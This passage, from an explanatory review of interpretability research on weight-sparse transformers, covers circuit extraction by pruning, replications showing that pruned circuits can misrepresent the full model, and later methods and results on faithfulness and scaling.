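| Sparse Transformer, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.05. Extra width alone may help a little, but most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons.

The researchers also trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and summarised how well they predicted text with the formula

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

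where $M$ is the width of the layers of neurons as a multiple of the model's basic width of 256, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. A modeller can undo this by making the layers $8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$ times as wide. Going from no limit at all to eight active neurons costs more: the dense model with the same loss was only an eighth as wide.

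A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one prediction on one prompt to within 5% of the original probability. This count leaves out the attention layers, and each neuron has 256 input and 256 output weights. All 35 models were trained only on very simple children's stories, so the formula may not hold for a model that must store more knowledge.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

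Gao and colleagues limited the weights instead. Their models have a design similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learned from Python code. Training went as follows:

1. Begin with every weight allowed to be nonzero, and update the weights in the usual way.
2. After each update, keep the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and set the others to zero. If a neuron may keep two weights out of 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps 0.9 and −0.5.
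3. Over the first half of training, steadily reduce the number kept. The sparsest models end with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

A removed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The researchers also set a mild limit on activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero. With so few weights, a neuron can use only a few inputs and outputs, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept widely. Activations became more concentrated, as measured by kurtosis, when the weights became sparser.

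To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it or deciding whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task they looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the model that could do the task by itself. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes a value, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

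They found the circuit by pruning. Each node has a switch $m_i$, and switching a node off freezes its activation $x_i$ at its average value $\bar x_i$:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad \min_m\; L_{\text{task}}(m) + c\sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}$$

The search balances accuracy on the task against the number of nodes left on. The researchers then kept just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which means the model gave the right answer a typical probability of 86%.

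At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Circuits shrank and predictions improved when the model was made larger with the same number of nonzero weights.

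Comparing circuits by edge count favours sparse models. If 20 units each read from 20 others, a dense circuit has 400 edges. A model with only one in ten weights nonzero would have about 40 edges, even if the same units performed the computation. Fewer edges make the computation easier for a person to trace, but they don't show that the model uses fewer units or a simpler method.

### How one model closes a string

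Circuit size also doesn't measure whether a person can understand the circuit, so Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The clearest one, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Attention does the main work. At each token, an attention head compares a number called a query with a number called a key from every earlier token. The better they match, the more the head copies from that earlier token, and what it copies is called the value. Suppose the model has read `print('hello` and has to close the string:

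1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. It marks where the string began.
2. Another neuron in the same layer is positive at a double quotation mark and negative at a single one. It records the type.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it looks back at the opening mark. The query is constant, because the head looks for the same thing every time.
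4. The head copies the second neuron's signal as its value. Here the signal is negative, which raises the probability of a single quotation mark.

A person can hold this in mind without much trouble. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the model. Some of its nodes mean the same thing throughout the training data, but others also respond to unrelated text, so the explanation is reliable for this task but less so for the model in general.

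### Errors that a circuit predicted

A model that closes nested lists must determine whether to write one bracket or two. The circuit for this task marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Averaging is a poor way to count because the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200.

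The researchers used this to predict two errors. In a very long nested list, the average should be too low, and the model should write one bracket where two are needed. If a comment before a simple list contains extra opening brackets, the average should be too high, and the model should write two brackets where one is needed. The full, unpruned model made both errors. Dense models of similar ability also failed on very long lists.

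This is stronger evidence than a small circuit or a plausible explanation of one, because the researchers used their explanation to find mistakes they had not yet seen. An auditor would want to do something similar. But the researchers chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and they simplified the bracket circuit further by removing units they judged redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They also left 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of their description. These have 1,217 edges to the rest of the model, compared with 283 for the parts they described.

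### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The main reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and zeros scattered through a block don't reduce the work. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits designed for solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible circuits that could skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and so are unlikely ever to be among the most capable.

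One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers took a dense model that was already trained and trained a sparse model to match it, along with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and applied the translated change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

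### When a circuit differs from the model

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges and still found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. On one of the three tasks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but further tests showed that they often did not match what the full model was doing.

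One test applied pruning to a real task and a nonsense version of it. The real task was to continue a phrase like "when Rita left," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about ten nodes for the real task and one of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task. The larger circuit gave the nonsense answer a typical probability above 95%. Choosing which parts of a network to switch off is a kind of training, and here it produced a behaviour that the full model did not have.

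Pruning could also change a unit's role. In one pruned circuit, a unit was negative for women's names, while in the full model the same unit was positive for men's names. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the preceding name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining values were close to zero at every token except names.

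The most worrying test for an auditor used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first person. Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second. The two methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such sentences, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability in same-gender sentences, so an auditor who relied on one of them would have predicted failures that the full model did not have.

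Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. If many units each contribute slightly to the right answer and pruning leaves only a few, their combined contribution is weak. Normalisation then amplifies it, so the few units appear to produce the answer on their own. Holding the scale at its original value is only a partial fix. It made the circuits much larger, and it made them behave more like the unpruned model when that model was large, but less so when it was small.

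In one important departure from the original method, Drori set removed activations to zero instead of to their average because that gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. On the pronoun task, averages gave circuits of about 100 nodes. The finding about bracket errors also withstands Drori's criticism because Gao and colleagues confirmed the errors in the full model. Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The results do undermine circuit size as a measure of success, because a researcher who looks only for smaller circuits with a low loss will tend to find misleading ones.

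### Extracting circuits more faithfully

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, built several corrections into a study of image classifiers. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and not the correct labels. Normalisation could not amplify the remaining units, because every such step divided by at least the scale from the full model:

$$\max(s_{\text{full}},\, s_{\text{circuit}})$$

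Zhang also compared circuits only after trimming them until each agreed with its own model to the same degree. Without the limit on amplification, sparse models had appeared to have smaller circuits.

With the corrections, the advantage disappeared. Zhang had removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The pruned models' circuits contained about three or nine times fewer weights than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuit for one class contained 15.0% of 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000, and the main pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. A simpler control supports the extraction method. Restoring the weights that pruning had removed from a class's circuit repaired most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

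This result does not refute Gao and colleagues, because Zhang's models first learned with all of their weights available, while Gao's learned with few connections from early in training. Drori wanted someone to use a more faithful extraction method to repeat the comparison of sparse and dense language models, but Zhang's study doesn't do that.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid sparse training by rewriting a finished dense model. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ as a product of two sparse ones:

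$$W \approx AB$$

A row of new units sits between $A$ and $B$, each reading from a few inputs and writing to a few outputs. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2 and adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained with sparse weights from the start (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), with the same number of nonzero weights and less than 1% of the training text.

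They also tested circuits from both models on four tasks, keeping only the circuit to see whether it was sufficient and removing only the circuit to see whether it was necessary. On two tasks, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit had almost no effect or even helped, so the model could evidently do those tasks some other way. This is another reason for caution about such circuits, but a weak one, because that model still had about a third of its weights, while the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues had a thousandth.

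Even a circuit that passes both tests may not be the only one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They then tested whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero used the same attention heads. The overlap between the ten most important heads in each was 0.67, the value for two lists that share eight heads out of ten. But many heads had tied scores, and for both models the software had broken ties by taking whichever head came first in its list. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

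Some of the researchers' circuits did reflect how the model worked. A proof of "p and q" needs one rule, while a proof of "(p and q) or r" combines two. In a sparse model, the researchers removed the units that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or more.

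Methods that limit activations have a similar weakness. Cross-layer transcoders replace a model's layers of neurons with sparse learned features that can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose workings are known. A transcoder turned this model's multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The shortcuts gave the right outputs, and common sparsity penalties rewarded them.

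### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights rather than circuits. They remove a single weight and try to describe the texts in which the removal matters. Because they leave the rest of the model intact, pruning can't create a false mechanism out of the remaining parts.

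For each weight in the sparse model, the researchers show another language model the places where removing the weight changed the predictions most. That language model then writes up to 100 short programs that each return yes or no for any position in a text. One weight, for example, matters when the current word is "import" or "from". To score a program, the researchers measure the sparse model's loss with the weight in place ($L_0$), without it ($L_\varnothing$), with it only where the program returns yes ($L_{\text{yes}}$), and with it only where the program returns no ($L_{\text{no}}$).

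$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{yes}}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0} \qquad \text{inverse} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{no}}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse})$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it. If restoring the weight only where the program returns yes lowers the loss to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.0008, the inverse recovery is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and returns yes for no more than half of all positions, a limit that excludes programs that always return yes.

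A description might pass by luck on the text it was based on, so the researchers tested each one again on ten new samples. They call a weight robustly interpretable if its average score on these samples reliably passes.

| Training data and type of model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
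| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| General text, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Only the two models trained on simple stories can be properly compared, because Drori built them with the same architecture and data. The robust rate is about six times higher in the sparse one. The Python model, from Gao and colleagues, differs from the general-text model, Pythia-70m, in design and training data as well as sparsity, so the contrast between 15.0% and 0.4% is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity alone.

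The number of weights without a description matters more to an auditor than the share with one. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero, so for every million possible connections it has about 20,000 real ones. Roughly 1,900 of these have a robust description and 18,000 don't. The dense model has all million connections, with about 15,000 described and 985,000 not. Sparse training therefore reduces the number of unexplained weights mainly by removing weights rather than by explaining them.

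The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most of them check for particular words or word fragments, since a short program can't easily test something like whether a phrase refers to a person, so weights with clear but more abstract roles would count as failures. Pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model was used, but the four models being compared always ranked in the same order.

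Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found detail that a description of a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Towards larger models

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, hoping that dense models use the same basic mechanisms. They could also train a sparse model to explain a larger model's behaviour on only a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception. They accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

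Sparse activations are easier to scale. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models of 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters that pass information through a small number of active features before every layer of neurons. The models have too many possible features to store a direction for each in memory, so they calculate each direction from the feature's number when they need it. Training the larger model took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability. On several measures of interpretability, the models matched or beat a dense model with an autoencoder added after training.

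Some large models have sparse activations. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, to save computing time. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that neurons in such models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grows when the model uses fewer experts per token. Whole experts often had a recognisable function, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

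Ordinary dense models may also be less tangled than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. This required no special training or autoencoder. But each neuron keeps all of its connections, so a person still has a great many weights to follow.
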